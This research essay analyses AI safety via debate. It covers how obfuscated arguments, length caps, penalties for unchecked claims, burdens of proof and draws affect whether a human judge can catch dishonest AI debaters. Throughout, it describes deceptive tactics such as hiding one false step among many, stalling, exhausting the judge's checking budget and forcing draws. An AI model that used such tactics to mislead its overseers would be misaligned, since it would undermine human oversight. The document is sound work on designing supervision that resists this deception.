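Barnes and Christiano's rules already included a "meta-debate" to address a different problem. Dishonest debaters sometimes made claims that were each correct but together gave a misleading impression. The honest debater had to contest a single claim, and none of them was false. Barnes and Christiano therefore had the debaters also address, in every round, which answer was better given everything said in that round. The honest debater could contest that question and explain why the implication was misleading. This doesn't help against the argument built from A, B and C, where the subclaims do imply the conclusion and one of them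 is false.

In a debate about obfuscation, the debaters would instead argue about whether they could find a flaw if there were one. This remedy might work in the RSA-2048 example, where the honest debater can explain why a mistake in the primality proof would be much easier to find than a factor.

Barnes worried about cases where the honest critic's suspicion is an intuition from experience that it can't justify to a lay judge. She thought debate probably wouldn't work very well for supervising knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data rather than from step-by-step reasoning. She mentioned imitative generalisation, a separate proposal for supervising what models learn from data, as an attempt to fill this gap.

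In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes described more precisely what a judge would need to know. She called a case "obfuscatable" if the debaters don't or wouldn't know which part of the tree contains the flaw. It isn't obfuscatable if the debate follows the structure of their own understanding closely enough for them to find that part easily. She hoped for a protocol that could tell these cases apart, so that the judge could trust some very large arguments even though a few errors would overturn them.

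Suppose a debate about obfuscation always got this right, and the judge rejected every obfuscatable argument. The results would be:

| | Debaters could easily find a flaw | Debaters could not |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion is true | The judge accepts it | The judge falsely rejects it |
| Conclusion is false | The critic finds the flaw | The judge correctly rejects it |

The judge would never accept a false argument, and would reject a true one only if it was itself obfuscatable. Some of the honest physics arguments might be rejected for this reason, since they were so unwieldy. Barnes adds that even a successful protocol wouldn't cover things that models know but can't support with an argument humans can understand.

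A less reliable judge would still do better than a coin toss. If the judge were right about obfuscation 80% of the time, they would accept 20% of obfuscated arguments. They would reject 20% of the true arguments in which the debaters could easily find any flaw, and 80% of those in which the debaters couldn't. If critics could ask for the extra debate without penalty, they would ask every time, so even claimants with clear arguments would have to win twice.

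The claimant also has to defend the claim that a flaw would be easy to find, and this defence might itself be long. If it takes 1,000 steps, the critic can object that it is too complex to check, and the judge faces the same problem again. The extra debate can help only if at least one debater has reasons short enough for the judge to check.

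## Length caps and penalties for unchecked claims

A judge who can't read a very long argument could cap how much each debater may say. A length cap hurts obfuscated arguments because they depend on length. The claimant in the ten-round example hides one false leaf among 1,024. Under a cap of 16 leaves, a judge with time to check 16 would always find the false one. Under a cap of 64, the same judge would find it in one debate out of four.

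The cap therefore stops these arguments completely only if the judge can check everything it allows. With a cap that tight, the judge hardly needs a critic, and every true argument that takes more than 16 leaves loses. Under a looser cap, the debaters still have work to do, but they also have a reason to compete over how to use the limited space.

### What a cap does to an honest debater

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied this competition in a simplified game called feature debate. A list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, describes the world completely, and the question is about some function of those features. The debaters can see every feature, but the judge at first knows only how likely each possible world is. On each turn, a debater reveals the value of one feature. After N turns each, the judge estimates the answer, and the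 debater whose answer is closer to the estimate scores higher.

The judge can check any one feature and penalize a lie, so Kovařík and Carey assume that everything the debaters reveal is true. A dishonest debater can then mislead the judge only by choosing which features to reveal.

If the answer depends on N features or fewer, the honest debater can reveal all of them, whatever the opponent does, and the true answer wins. If it depends on even one more, the judge can end up completely wrong. Suppose the question is whether ten switches are all on, and the judge thinks each switch is equally likely to be on or off. All ten are in fact on. The honest debater says so and reveals one switch per turn, while the dishonest debater says no and talks about other things. The judge's final belief depends on the cap:

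| Turns per debater | Judge's belief that all ten switches are on |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 25% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 | 100% |

The error is even larger if each feature can take any value between 0 and 1 and the question is whether all ten equal exactly 1. The judge thinks an exact 1 has no chance, so even after seeing nine of them, the judge's estimate that all ten equal 1 is still zero.

Now suppose one switch is off. The debater who says "no" is honest and can win under any cap by revealing that switch. A tight cap favours "no" whether it is true or false, because "no" has the shorter case. The cap's effect depends on how much each side has to show, which depends on how the question is constructed.

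A length cap can make an honest debater lose even when it knows exactly what to say. The debaters in this example know everything about the world, so the harm doesn't come from obfuscation.

### Using up the other side's turns

A dishonest critic can make the honest case longer. Suppose a claimant argues that a bridge is safe. The critic truthfully reports that the steel came from a recalled batch, which is alarming. The claimant replies, also truthfully, that the builder had the steel retested and it passed. The judge's view of the bridge is now the same as before the objection, but the claimant has one turn fewer to make the rest of its case.

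Kovařík and Carey add this kind of stalling to their model with two extra features, x and y. If x is exactly 1 and y isn't, the answer becomes zero. Otherwise x and y make no difference. They call x = 1 an "unlikely problem" and y = 1 an "equally unlikely fix". Both are so unlikely that the judge's first estimate ignores them. When the critic reveals that x = 1, the estimate falls to zero and stays there until the claimant reveals that y = 1.

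In a stronger version, the claimant needs *k* turns to explain away a problem that the critic raised in one. If the original case takes K turns and the critic raises *d* problems, the claimant needs K + *dk* turns, and the critic wins if that is more than N. For example, suppose K is 6 and the cap is 10:

- If each fix takes one turn, the critic has to raise five problems.
- If each fix takes five turns, one problem is enough. Doubling the cap to 20 only means that the critic has to raise three.

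An honest critic can also raise a problem late in the debate, one that is real and can't be fixed. If the cap ends the debate before the claimant can answer, the judge sees an unanswered problem whether or not it could have been fixed. Ignoring late problems would protect an honest claimant from stalling, but it would also protect a dishonest claimant from a critic who needed most of the debate to find the flaw. Kovařík and Carey mention holding a separate debate about whether someone is arguing fairly, but warn that this question may be harder to judge than the original one.

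Barnes and colleagues saw a cruder form of stalling in their physics debates. In one about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if uneven freezing had made the ice's density vary. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question.

Their limit of 250 characters also made it very hard for debaters to refer precisely to a concept, particularly one that the judge didn't know. A dishonest debater could make a vague claim and later say they had meant whatever was most convenient. The team let debaters label a passage and refer back to it by number, which saved some space. They also kept cross-examination outside the main debate so that it wouldn't use up the judge's time.

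#### Checking whether a cap is doing damage

Kovařík and Carey suggest that if changing the order in which the debaters speak makes a large difference to their scores, the debate probably isn't finding the truth. This test would catch a debate in which the judge sides with whoever spoke last. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of switches are on, and the judge expects nearly every switch to be off. Each time a debater reveals one that is on, the judge becomes confident of the opposite answer, so the result depends on who is speaking when the debate reaches its length cap.

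But the test misses the problem in the ten-switch example, because an honest debater who can't fit its case under the cap loses in either order. With five turns each, the judge ends at a probability of 3.1% whoever speaks first.

Caps do much less harm when later arguments matter less than earlier ones. When someone is choosing a car, for instance, each advantage or drawback may be roughly independent evidence. Kovařík and Carey show that the judge can then add up the arguments' strengths, and each debater does best to use its strongest ones. If the debaters present their strongest arguments first, the judge can stop early. Suppose the losing debater needs five more units of evidence to change the result, has three turns left, and has just made an argument worth one unit. Its remaining arguments can add at most three units, so it can't catch up.

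They prove a similar result for questions in which each feature's maximum effect on the answer is half that of the feature before it. If L is the limit on the total change, the error after N rounds is at most L ÷ 2^√N, with √N rounded down. After 100 rounds, that is less than a thousandth of L.

The argument built from A, B and C has no such pattern, because the last leaf can overturn the conclusion as easily as the first. A long mathematical proof is similar. In both cases, a judge who has heard 90% of the steps may still know little about whether the conclusion is true.

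### Writing the whole argument down

Arguments are capped because the judge can't read longer ones, but the judge doesn't have to read everything the claimant writes. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that both debaters begin by writing detailed arguments in language the judge can understand. Each would read the other's argument and could then quote a short passage from it. If the critic said a passage had no support, the claimant would have to quote the sentences that supported it.

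The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues turns a similar idea into a protocol with a proof. In its simplest form:

1. The claimant writes out the whole argument, in steps that a person could check.
2. The critic names one step that it says is wrong, and the earlier steps on which it depends.
3. The judge reads only those steps. If the disputed step is wrong, the critic wins, and if it is right, the claimant wins.

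The symmetry objection doesn't apply here, because the critic has to name a specific step and the judge can check it. A false argument has at least one wrong written step, which an honest critic can find by going through them all. If the argument is correct, a dishonest critic can only name a step that is right. When human judgements are consistent and the debaters can predict them accurately, the judge never wrongly accepts or rejects an argument that the claimant can write out.

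The rule also blocks the usual ways of hiding a flaw. A claimant that relies on A, a statement that nobody can settle, must write out a proof of it. If it just asserts A, the critic can name that line as unsupported. In the RSA-2048 example, the dishonest debater claims that a huge range of numbers contains no prime factors. To support this by direct search, it would have to list more failed divisions than it could ever write down. The honest debater's primality test needs only about 2,048 rounds of squaring a number and taking a remainder, plus a proof that the test works, which is long but possible to write out.

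#### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of the written argument the judge needs to read. It treats the argument as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations that each combine two earlier values. The claimant writes down the result of every operation, and the critic disputes one. The judge reads the location of that operation, its result and the two values that went into it. For a circuit of *s* operations, this is at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

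The judge reads about 23 bits for a million operations and about 43 for a trillion. Tightly limiting what the judge reads therefore doesn't reduce accuracy, but tightly limiting what the claimant writes can reduce it a lot. However, the 2026 result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and a person checking a step in a real argument needs far more than 23 bits of context.

#### Steps that need human judgement

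Many arguments include steps on which reasonable people disagree. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues uses the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. The claimant excludes a study and predicts that three quarters of people would agree it has such a flaw. If the critic disputes the prediction, human raters judge that one study, and the claimant wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

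This version guarantees only that an honest claimant with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time and that a false claim wins at most 40% of the time. A judge who took the majority result of 101 independent repetitions would reduce each error rate to about 2%.

The number of human judgements grows with the square of K, which measures how much small errors in predicting those judgements can change the final result, but not with the length of the argument. Even when K is 1, the protocol as written requires roughly 20 million judgements of the disputed step. This figure comes from a worst-case proof, and a practical version would presumably use far fewer.

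#### What the judge loses

Barnes agreed that the scheme suggested under the 2020 post works, but said it covers only questions for which the debaters can write down the whole argument, so it reaches MA rather than PSPACE, the class she and Christiano had originally hoped to reach. Another reply in the thread describes the scheme as close to how debate would probably run in practice.

The letters in MA stand for Merlin, a wizard who writes the proof, and Arthur, the judge who checks it. A yes-or-no question is in MA if:

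- when the answer is yes, Merlin can write a proof that Arthur accepts more than two thirds of the time;
- when the answer is no, Arthur accepts any proof that Merlin writes less than one third of the time.

For example, Merlin can prove that 8,051 is composite by writing 83 × 97, and Arthur only has to multiply. But a proof that White can force a win in a board game has to include a reply to everything Black might do, so if Black has ten choices on each of 20 moves, the proof covers 10²⁰ lines of play. In the original version of debate, the two debaters would play just one of those lines. Replacing PSPACE with MA means giving up questions like this, unless somebody finds a shorter proof.

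The same problem can arise in more ordinary work. An AI system may have learned shortcuts that solve a problem in a few steps that no person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* says that a version people could check might be about as long as all the text the system was trained on. For example, if the human version needs the cube of the number of steps in the AI version, 10,000 steps become a trillion. The post tries to avoid writing them all by expanding only the steps that the critic disputes, but this makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

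Requiring the claimant to write out every step therefore also caps the length of an argument, at the number of steps the claimant can write and the critic can read. If that number is a million, the judge can rely on true arguments of up to a million steps but can't use this method for longer ones. A machine-checked proof, in which a program verifies every step, also has to be short enough for somebody to write.

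### Charging for claims that nobody has checked

A designer who wants to allow longer arguments could let the claimant leave parts of them unchecked and charge it for doing so. Suppose an argument contains N claims, the judge doesn't check a share *u* of them, and each unchecked claim costs λ points. The claimant then loses:

λ*u*N

This formula doesn't depend on whether the argument is true. Suppose an argument has 1,024 claims, the judge checks 24 and leaves 1,000 unchecked, and winning is worth 1,000 points. If λ is 2, the penalty is 2,000 points and the claimant would do better to say nothing. If λ is 0.5, the penalty is 500 points and the claimant still gains by arguing. An honest claimant with a true complex argument will make the same choice as a dishonest one with an obfuscated argument.

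The claimant can also reduce its penalty by changing how it divides up the argument. It could combine ten small claims into one large one and be penalized once instead of ten times. The judge would then have a harder claim to check and less information about where a flaw might be. An honest claimant that spells out every step would receive a larger penalty than one that doesn't. If the penalty depended on the share of unchecked claims instead of the number, a claimant could reduce it by adding lots of trivial claims that take almost no time to check. Suppose the judge checks 20 claims out of 25, leaving 20% unchecked. If the claimant adds 75 trivial ones and the judge checks those too, only 5% remain unchecked, although the same five claims still have no support.

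#### Exhausting the judge's budget

The critic can also affect the penalty by choosing how many claims to dispute. Suppose the judge checks only disputed claims, since a sensible judge would spend no time on claims that both debaters accept. The argument has 100 claims and the judge has time to check 20. If the critic disputes ten, the judge checks them all and the claimant loses nothing. If the critic disputes all 100, the judge leaves 80 unchecked and the claimant loses 80λ, even if every claim is true.

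If some claims take longer to check than others, the critic can do this while disputing fewer of them. It could first dispute a true claim that takes an hour to verify, leaving the judge no time to check the rest.

Barnes and colleagues allowed debaters to make any number of objections, but limited them to 250 characters in total. This limit makes it harder to dispute everything, although a critic could still reject every claim in one short sentence. They told judges to assume that the other claims had no obvious faults if no objection remained in dispute and there was still room for another round. This rule avoids penalizing honest claimants for unchecked claims, but also helps a dishonest claimant whose critic can't find the flaw.

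Penalizing the critic for each disputed claim that turns out to be true has the same weakness as penalizing failed objections. Suppose the judge checks 20 disputed claims at random. A dishonest critic of a true argument is penalized for all 20, while an honest critic of an obfuscated argument with one false claim in 1,024 is penalized for 19.98 on average.

#### Knowledge that a judge can't check

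A penalty for unchecked claims can particularly disadvantage experts whose knowledge comes from seeing many examples. Barnes doubted that debate could supervise this kind of knowledge well. An experienced translator may know that a sentence would sound odd to a native speaker but have no argument for this beyond years of reading. A judge who doesn't know the language would see this as an unchecked claim.

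A translation might depend on 200 such judgements, and the penalty would be 200λ even if they were all correct. The translator could try to justify each one with rules of grammar and examples of usage, but this would replace one claim that the judge can't check with several. A dishonest claimant can choose claims that keep the penalty low.

Some claims are easy to check even when they are hard to explain. Barnes and colleagues had trouble with a question about how slinkies behave. Videos showed clearly what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation. The team decided to avoid such questions because they didn't expect debate to work on them. A debater who could show the judge the video would avoid a penalty for unchecked claims, while one who had to explain the behaviour from first principles might receive a large one.

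### When a penalty can tell true from false

A penalty for unchecked claims can favour true arguments if their claims are easier to verify. Suppose a claimant must either supply evidence for a claim or take a penalty of λ. An honest claimant who says that 8,051 is composite will supply a single multiplication, 83 × 97, and avoid the penalty. A dishonest claimant who says the same of 8,053, which is prime, will have to take the penalty because no such evidence exists.

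Some true claims take a lot of work to prove. To show by trial division that 8,053 is prime, a debater has to divide it by all 24 primes up to 89. Whether a penalty works therefore depends on the kinds of claims in an argument.

Take three arguments with 100 claims each, and let λ be 5 points. The claimant chooses the cheaper of supplying evidence and paying the charge:

| Argument | Cost of evidence for each claim | What the claimant does | Total cost |
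|---|---|---|---|
| True, with claims that are easy to verify | 1 point | Supplies evidence | 100 points |
| Obfuscated | 10 points | Pays the charge | 500 points |
| True, with claims that are hard to verify | 10 points | Pays the charge | 500 points |

If winning is worth 300 points, only the claimant with the easily verified true argument gains by making it. The judge therefore avoids accepting the false argument, but also doesn't hear the true argument in the last row.

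Providing evidence for the obfuscated argument loses the claimant many points even though nearly all of its claims are true, because they rest on statements that neither debater can settle. A dishonest claimant could reduce its loss to 104 points, almost the same as the honest claimant's, by using 99 claims that are easy to verify and one that is false. But the false claim would be the only one without evidence, so the critic could spot it and dispute it immediately.

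The charge is therefore most useful in subjects where an honest claimant can easily support nearly every step, such as calculations or claims about documents that the judge can look up, and least useful where honest experts and dishonest claimants both depend on claims that take a lot of work to verify. In the example, a designer could admit the true argument in the last row only by making winning worth more than 500 points or reducing the charge to below 3, and either change would make the obfuscated argument worthwhile too.

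## Priors, defaults and the burden of proof

Penalties and length caps leave some disputes unresolved, but the judge still has to rule on them. Courts handle the same problem with a burden of proof, which means that the side with the burden loses if the evidence doesn't settle the case. A designer could give a debate judge a similar default verdict. The judge could also start from a prior, a belief about how often unresolved arguments turn out to be true. Both methods treat the two sides unequally on purpose, so they may seem to avoid the symmetry objection.

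### When the judge should accept

Let *p* be the judge's belief that an argument is correct, after hearing the whole debate. If the judge accepts the argument, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false acceptance. If the judge rejects it, the expected cost is *p* times the cost of a false rejection. Accepting is therefore cheaper when:

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > cost of a false acceptance ÷ cost of a false rejection

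The left side is the odds that the argument is correct. By Bayes' rule, these equal the odds before the debate times the evidence ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the argument is correct than if it is flawed. The judge should therefore accept when:

prior odds × evidence ratio > cost of a false acceptance ÷ cost of a false rejection

Legal standards of proof correspond to different numbers on the right side. Kaplow (2012) works out some of them in *Burden of Proof*. The ordinary US civil standard, "more likely than not", corresponds to 1. A judge who must be 75% sure uses 3, and one who must be 95% sure uses 19.

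Kaplow complains that courts rarely connect these numbers to the harm the errors do. In medicine, the right threshold for treating an illness depends on how much the treatment helps sick patients and harms healthy ones, so nobody would treat every illness whose probability is above 50% and leave the rest alone. He adds that high stakes alone don't justify a strict standard, because if both errors become ten times as harmful, the ratio between the two harms stays the same.

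### 1,000 unresolved disputes

Suppose debaters fail to settle 1,000 disputes, and the claimant has a true complex argument in 600 of them and an obfuscated one in the other 400. The prior odds that the argument is a true one are 600 to 400, or 1.5. The two kinds of argument look alike to the judge, so the evidence ratio is close to 1 and every dispute gets the same verdict. Accepting by default produces 400 false acceptances, and rejecting by default produces 600 false rejections.

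| Cost of a false acceptance | Cost of a false rejection | Total cost of accepting | Total cost of rejecting | Cheaper default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 400 | 600 | Accept |
| 1 | 3 | 400 | 1,800 | Accept |
| 1.5 | 1 | 600 | 600 | Either |
| 3 | 1 | 1,200 | 600 | Reject |
| 10 | 1 | 4,000 | 600 | Reject |

The right default can prevent many errors, but it doesn't help the judge tell true arguments from false ones. The false acceptance and false rejection rates still add up to 100%. Choosing verdicts at random doesn't help either. If 600 of 1,000 arguments were true and the judge accepted a random 60% to match, the judge would accept 240 false arguments and reject 240 true ones. That makes 480 errors, compared with 400 from accepting everything.

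Better evidence reduces the total number of errors. If each argument has 1,000 steps and each obfuscated one has a single flaw, checking 20 random steps of every argument catches eight of the 400 obfuscated arguments, and checking 500 catches 200. Kaplow summarizes the relationship by saying that accuracy roughly determines how many errors a legal system makes, while the burden of proof determines how many of them are false positives and how many are false negatives.

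This also limits how strict a judge can reasonably be. A judge who wants to be 95% sure needs an evidence ratio of 19 ÷ 1.5, or about 12.7. The judge reaches that ratio only after checking about 920 of the 1,000 steps and finding no errors. A judge who checks fewer steps rejects every argument, including the 600 true ones.

A designer can reduce the harm from a wrong answer by limiting what it can affect. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI research agent that works in an offline data centre, which its operators reset regularly. The operators also keep training the agent while it is in use, so a few mistakes can do only a little damage before the training corrects them. A false acceptance does less harm there than in software that runs a hospital, so accepting by default might do less harm than rejecting by default. But this depends on wrong answers staying rare, and a default can make them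 much more common.

### How the rule changes the arguments

The 600 and 400 in the example are fixed. In training they wouldn't be, because debaters learn which arguments win.

Courts have the same difficulty. Kaplow describes evidence that appears in 10% of cases where someone did something harmful and in 5% of cases where someone did something innocent that looks similar. If 100 cases of each kind come to court, the evidence appears in ten harmful cases and five innocent ones, so someone with this evidence against them is probably guilty. If the threat of punishment has deterred most of the harmful acts and only 20 harmful cases come to court alongside the 100 innocent ones, the evidence appears in two harmful cases and five innocent ones, so someone with the same evidence against them is probably innocent. The number of guilty people in court depends partly on how readily the court convicts.

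According to Kaplow, making convictions easier deters harmful acts but also discourages useful activities that a court might mistake for harmful ones. Similarly, rejecting arguments by default in debate deters obfuscated arguments but also discourages true complex ones.

Suppose a judge decides unresolved disputes by coin toss, and the designer finds that 600 of them involve true arguments and 400 involve obfuscated false ones. Wrongly accepting an argument and wrongly rejecting one are equally bad, so the designer has the judge accept by default and expects 400 errors. But every obfuscated argument now wins. There may be another 1,000 debates in which the claimant used to admit that it didn't know, or lost with a simple false argument. After more training, the claimant obfuscates in those too. The judge then accepts 600 true arguments and 1,400 false ones, making 1,400 errors.

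The designer then switches to rejecting by default. Unresolved arguments no longer win, so claimants gradually stop making them. An obfuscated argument takes little effort to build, while a true complex one may take a great deal, so the true ones may disappear first. If 50 true arguments and 200 obfuscated ones are left, only 20% of unresolved arguments are true, and the records seem to show that rejecting was right all along. Yet claimants could still make the other 550 true arguments if those arguments could win. A base rate measured under one rule therefore can't justify a different rule, and it may not be good evidence even for the rule under which it was measured.

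Counting false rejections can mislead in the same way. Suppose claimants expect to lose, so they submit only ten true complex arguments, and the judge rejects all ten. If a better rule encourages them to submit 1,000 and the judge rejects 5%, false rejections rise from ten to 50, but 950 more true arguments win. Kaplow finds the same effect in courts, where demanding stronger evidence can increase the number of innocent people found liable, because more people then risk doing innocent things that could be mistaken for wrongdoing.

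A judge who keeps updating the prior still loses whatever advantage a favourable prior offered, because debaters gain from obfuscating as long as the judge accepts their arguments. Suppose there are 600 true arguments, and accepting an obfuscated argument is as bad as rejecting a true one. The judge prefers to accept while there are fewer than 600 obfuscated arguments, so their number rises to 600. At that point, accepting every argument is as bad as rejecting every argument. If a false acceptance is three times as bad as a false rejection, the number stops at 200, but accepting everything is still as bad as rejecting everything.

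The judge could instead accept unresolved arguments so rarely that obfuscation isn't worth the effort. If an obfuscated argument takes ten points of effort and winning is worth 1,000 points, the judge can accept at most 1% of unresolved arguments. The judge then rejects 99% of true complex arguments too, and any honest claimant whose argument takes more than ten points of effort does better to drop it.

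The decision rule works better when the debaters are no longer learning and the only decision is whether to act on an answer. Kaplow draws a similar line between punishing past conduct and regulating future conduct. An agency deciding whether to approve a drug can reasonably weigh the likely benefits against the likely harms. It may approve a drug that helps fewer than half of patients if it helps those patients enormously and the side effects are mild. In AI debate, however, the judge's verdict usually both picks an answer and trains the debaters.

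### "Assume it's unsafe" and "the claimant must prove it"

A default can favour an answer or a debater, and *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* mentions examples of each. The presumption of innocence favours an answer, as does the assumption that a building site is safe to visit. The philosopher Bill Lycan proposes a default about debaters, under which anyone who claims that something is necessarily true has to argue for it.

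In a debate about whether some code is safe, "assume it's unsafe" and "the claimant must prove it" give the same verdict if the claimant says that the code is safe. They differ if the claimant says that it's unsafe:

| The claimant's unresolved argument | "Assume it's unsafe" | "The claimant must prove it" |
|---|---|---|
| True complex argument that the code is safe | False rejection | False rejection |
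| Obfuscated argument that the code is safe | Correct rejection | Correct rejection |
| True complex argument that the code is unsafe | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| Obfuscated argument that the code is unsafe | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

If the default is to assume that code is unsafe, whoever argues that it's unsafe wins by keeping the dispute unresolved. A dishonest critic can do this with a complexity objection, and a dishonest claimant can do it with an obfuscated argument about a vulnerability that doesn't exist. Debaters who choose their own answers would soon learn to call all complicated code unsafe. That may be tolerable if unsafe code does far more harm than a delay, since this kind of default at least lets the designer choose the less harmful answer. But the default also depends on how the designer words the question. A team that asks whether a patch is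 safe and a team that asks whether it's safe to do without the patch would make opposite assumptions about the same patch.

A default of this kind can arise even if nobody chooses it. In *Pro Arguments, Con Arguments and Status Quo Bias*, Spiegler models debates about several issues at once and finds that arguments against an option are more effective than arguments for one. Some arguments against both the status quo and a comprehensive reform still settle the debate in favour of the status quo.

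The rule "the claimant must prove it" removes the reward for obfuscation whatever the answer is, so it is more useful against dishonest claimants. But it gives the whole advantage to dishonest critics. The third row of the table is particularly worrying, because a critic can get a correct warning about a real vulnerability dismissed by insisting that the argument for it is too complex.

The designer also has to specify which debater is the claimant. In the RSA-2048 example, one debater claims that the number has factors and the other claims that it has none. Each has a long argument and attacks the other's. Whichever debater has the burden of proof loses if nothing gets resolved, so each will try to shift it to the other. It doesn't help to require debaters to prove whatever they assert, because "there is a flaw somewhere in this argument" is an assertion too. If the critic has to prove that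 and can't, the judge accepts the argument by default.

*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) recounts the views of Gaskins, a critic of how courts use burdens of proof. He thinks that in public argument generally, skilful advocates use the burden of proof to direct arguments from ignorance at each other, such as "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". Allen published a rebuttal in 1994. Even if Gaskins is wrong about courts, training would push AI debaters towards such arguments wherever they win.

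### Calling it a draw

The judge could refuse to choose and declare a draw, but Buhl and colleagues describe an obfuscated argument as a way for a dishonest debater to force one. Suppose a win is worth 1,000 points, a draw 500 and a loss nothing. A debater who gives the correct answer against an opponent who gives the same one can expect 500 points, since neither has an advantage. A debater who defends a false answer with an obfuscated argument also gets 500. Training then rewards the false answer as much as the correct one, and it rewards an obfuscated defence of a false answer more than one the critic can refute.

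Changing the value of a draw turns it into one of the other defaults. If a draw gives the claimant 300 points and the critic 700, the claimant carries part of the burden of proof, and a dishonest critic gains more by preventing a resolution. If both get no points, a dishonest debater no longer gains from a draw, but an honest claimant with a true complex argument also gets nothing.

How to treat the question itself is a separate decision. Kovařík and Carey's model breaks ties at random, which would give about 200 false acceptances and 300 false rejections in the 1,000 disputes. They also mention letting the judge ignore a suspicious or uninformative debate, which would give no wrong verdicts but leave all 1,000 questions unanswered. If each wrong verdict does one unit of harm, leaving a question unanswered is the best choice when it does less than 0.4 units, because accepting everything does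 an average of 0.4 units per question.

Buhl and colleagues expect their protocol to return no answer, rather than a false one, on questions for which its guarantee fails. They concede that the protocol won't be very useful if this happens on a large fraction of the questions people care about. In practice, returning no answer often has the same effect as returning one. If a company releases code only after a debate approves it, an undecided debate blocks the release just as a verdict of "unsafe" would.

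### When an uneven burden is the best rule

Economists have studied how a listener who can check very little should treat a speaker who wants to win. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) analyses the problem with one speaker and two facts. In one example, an employer wants to hire a worker only if both of the worker's previous jobs went well, but has time to call just one former employer. The worker knows how both jobs went and will say whatever is most likely to get them hired.

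The employer announces a rule in advance. The rule can depend on what the worker says and on the result of the call, and the employer can choose at random whom to call. The best rule makes the fewest mistakes, where a mistake is either turning away a qualified worker or hiring an unqualified one.

Three kinds of worker matter here: those who did well in both jobs, those who did badly only in the first, and those who did badly only in the second. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that for any rule, the chances of a mistake about each of the three must add up to at least 100%. To see why, take whatever claim works best for the qualified worker. When the employer hears it, one of these things happens:

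1. The employer rejects the worker without calling anyone, which is a mistake about the qualified worker.
2. The employer accepts without calling anyone, which lets in both of the others if they make the same claim.
3. The employer calls the first job and hears good news. A worker who did badly only in the second job could have made the same claim and passed the same check.
4. The employer calls the second job, and a worker who did badly only in the first could have passed.

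If the employer rejects even after good news, he again wrongly rejects the qualified worker. He makes at least one mistake in every case, so the rule can only move mistakes from one kind of worker to another.

The best rule makes its mistakes where they do the least damage. Suppose that out of 1,000 applicants, 200 did well in both jobs, 300 did badly only in the first, 300 did badly only in the second, and 200 did badly in both. Rejecting everyone makes 200 mistakes. Calling one former employer at random makes 300 on average, because it lets in half of the 600 applicants who did badly in only one job. Rejecting everyone is therefore better, and no other rule can beat it. If the numbers were 400, 200, 200 and 200, rejecting everyone would make 400 mistakes and calling at random would make only 200.

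The extreme burden of proof, where the speaker loses whatever they say, is optimal in this example because qualified workers are rare and one call reveals too little. Glazer and Rubinstein give a starker case. A speaker has two numbers from 1 to 10 and wants to persuade the listener that they are the same. All 100 pairs are equally likely and only ten match. Rejecting everyone makes ten mistakes, and no rule does better. If the listener instead checks one number at random, a speaker with a 3 and a 7 can claim to have two 3s and go undetected half the time, so the 90 unequal pairs produce 45 mistakes.

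#### Applying the model to obfuscated arguments

The same comparison works for the 1,000 unresolved disputes. Divide each argument into parts, let each obfuscated argument have one false part, and let the judge check one part at random. The results depend heavily on the number of parts:

| Parts in each argument | False acceptances after one random check | False rejections if the judge rejects everything | Rejecting everything is cheaper if a false acceptance costs more than |
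|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 600 | 3 false rejections |
| 10 | 360 | 600 | 1.67 false rejections |
| 1,024 | 399.6 | 600 | 1.502 false rejections |

An uneven burden of proof can therefore be optimal when neither debater can locate the flaw. The condition for this is even easier to meet, because checking has become almost worthless. But the burden is optimal only in that it leads to the less harmful mistake, and the judge still rejects all 600 true arguments.

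Glazer and Rubinstein show that with only two facts, the listener can keep the chance of a mistake to one third at most by either rejecting everyone or checking at random. This limit doesn't hold for longer arguments. If half of the unresolved arguments are true and each has 1,024 parts, both rules are wrong about half the time. The model also assumes a fixed mix of speakers, but training would change that mix.

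The best rules in these models often work because the speaker knows which fact to show. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, the speaker has two scores between 0 and 1, and the listener should accept if they add up to at least 1. A listener who ignores the speaker and checks one score makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. A listener who lets the speaker choose which score to show, and accepts if it is at least two thirds, is wrong only a sixth of the time. A speaker who didn't know which score was higher couldn't help the listener this way, and neither can a critic who doesn't know which subclaim is false.

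The difference is even clearer with two debaters. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2000) consider a question with five equally important aspects, where the right answer is the one that most of them support. Both debaters know all five aspects but can only present points in their own favour, and the listener has time for two points. The best rule gives the wrong answer in three of the 32 possible states. Under this rule, one debater speaks first and the other must give a specific reply. After some opening points, only one of the four possible replies will win.

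The paper also mentions a rule that makes no mistakes. One debater lists three aspects that supposedly support its answer, and the other wins only by showing that one of them doesn't. A debater with the right answer can always list three that do, while a debater with the wrong answer has to include a false one, which the opponent exposes. Both debaters have a burden under this rule, and the listener checks only one point.

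This rule works only if the critic knows which one of the three items is false. A critic who has to guess will miss it two thirds of the time, and the listener will then accept the wrong answer. With one false item among 1,024, the listener accepts the wrong answer about 99.9% of the time. Putting the burden of proof on the claimant prevents this, but it also means rejecting correct lists.

#### Giving the burden to whoever knows more

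Courts sometimes put the burden of proof on the party best placed to know the facts. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) studies an arbitrator who must set the compensation that one party owes another. The parties can't submit false evidence, but they can withhold evidence that hurts them. If the arbitrator knew what evidence each party had, the arbitrator could treat silence as an admission, and the facts would come out. The arbitrator doesn't know this, and so can't tell whether a silent party is hiding evidence or has none. Shin derives a simple rule for the arbitrator and shows how it should change as the parties' information changes.

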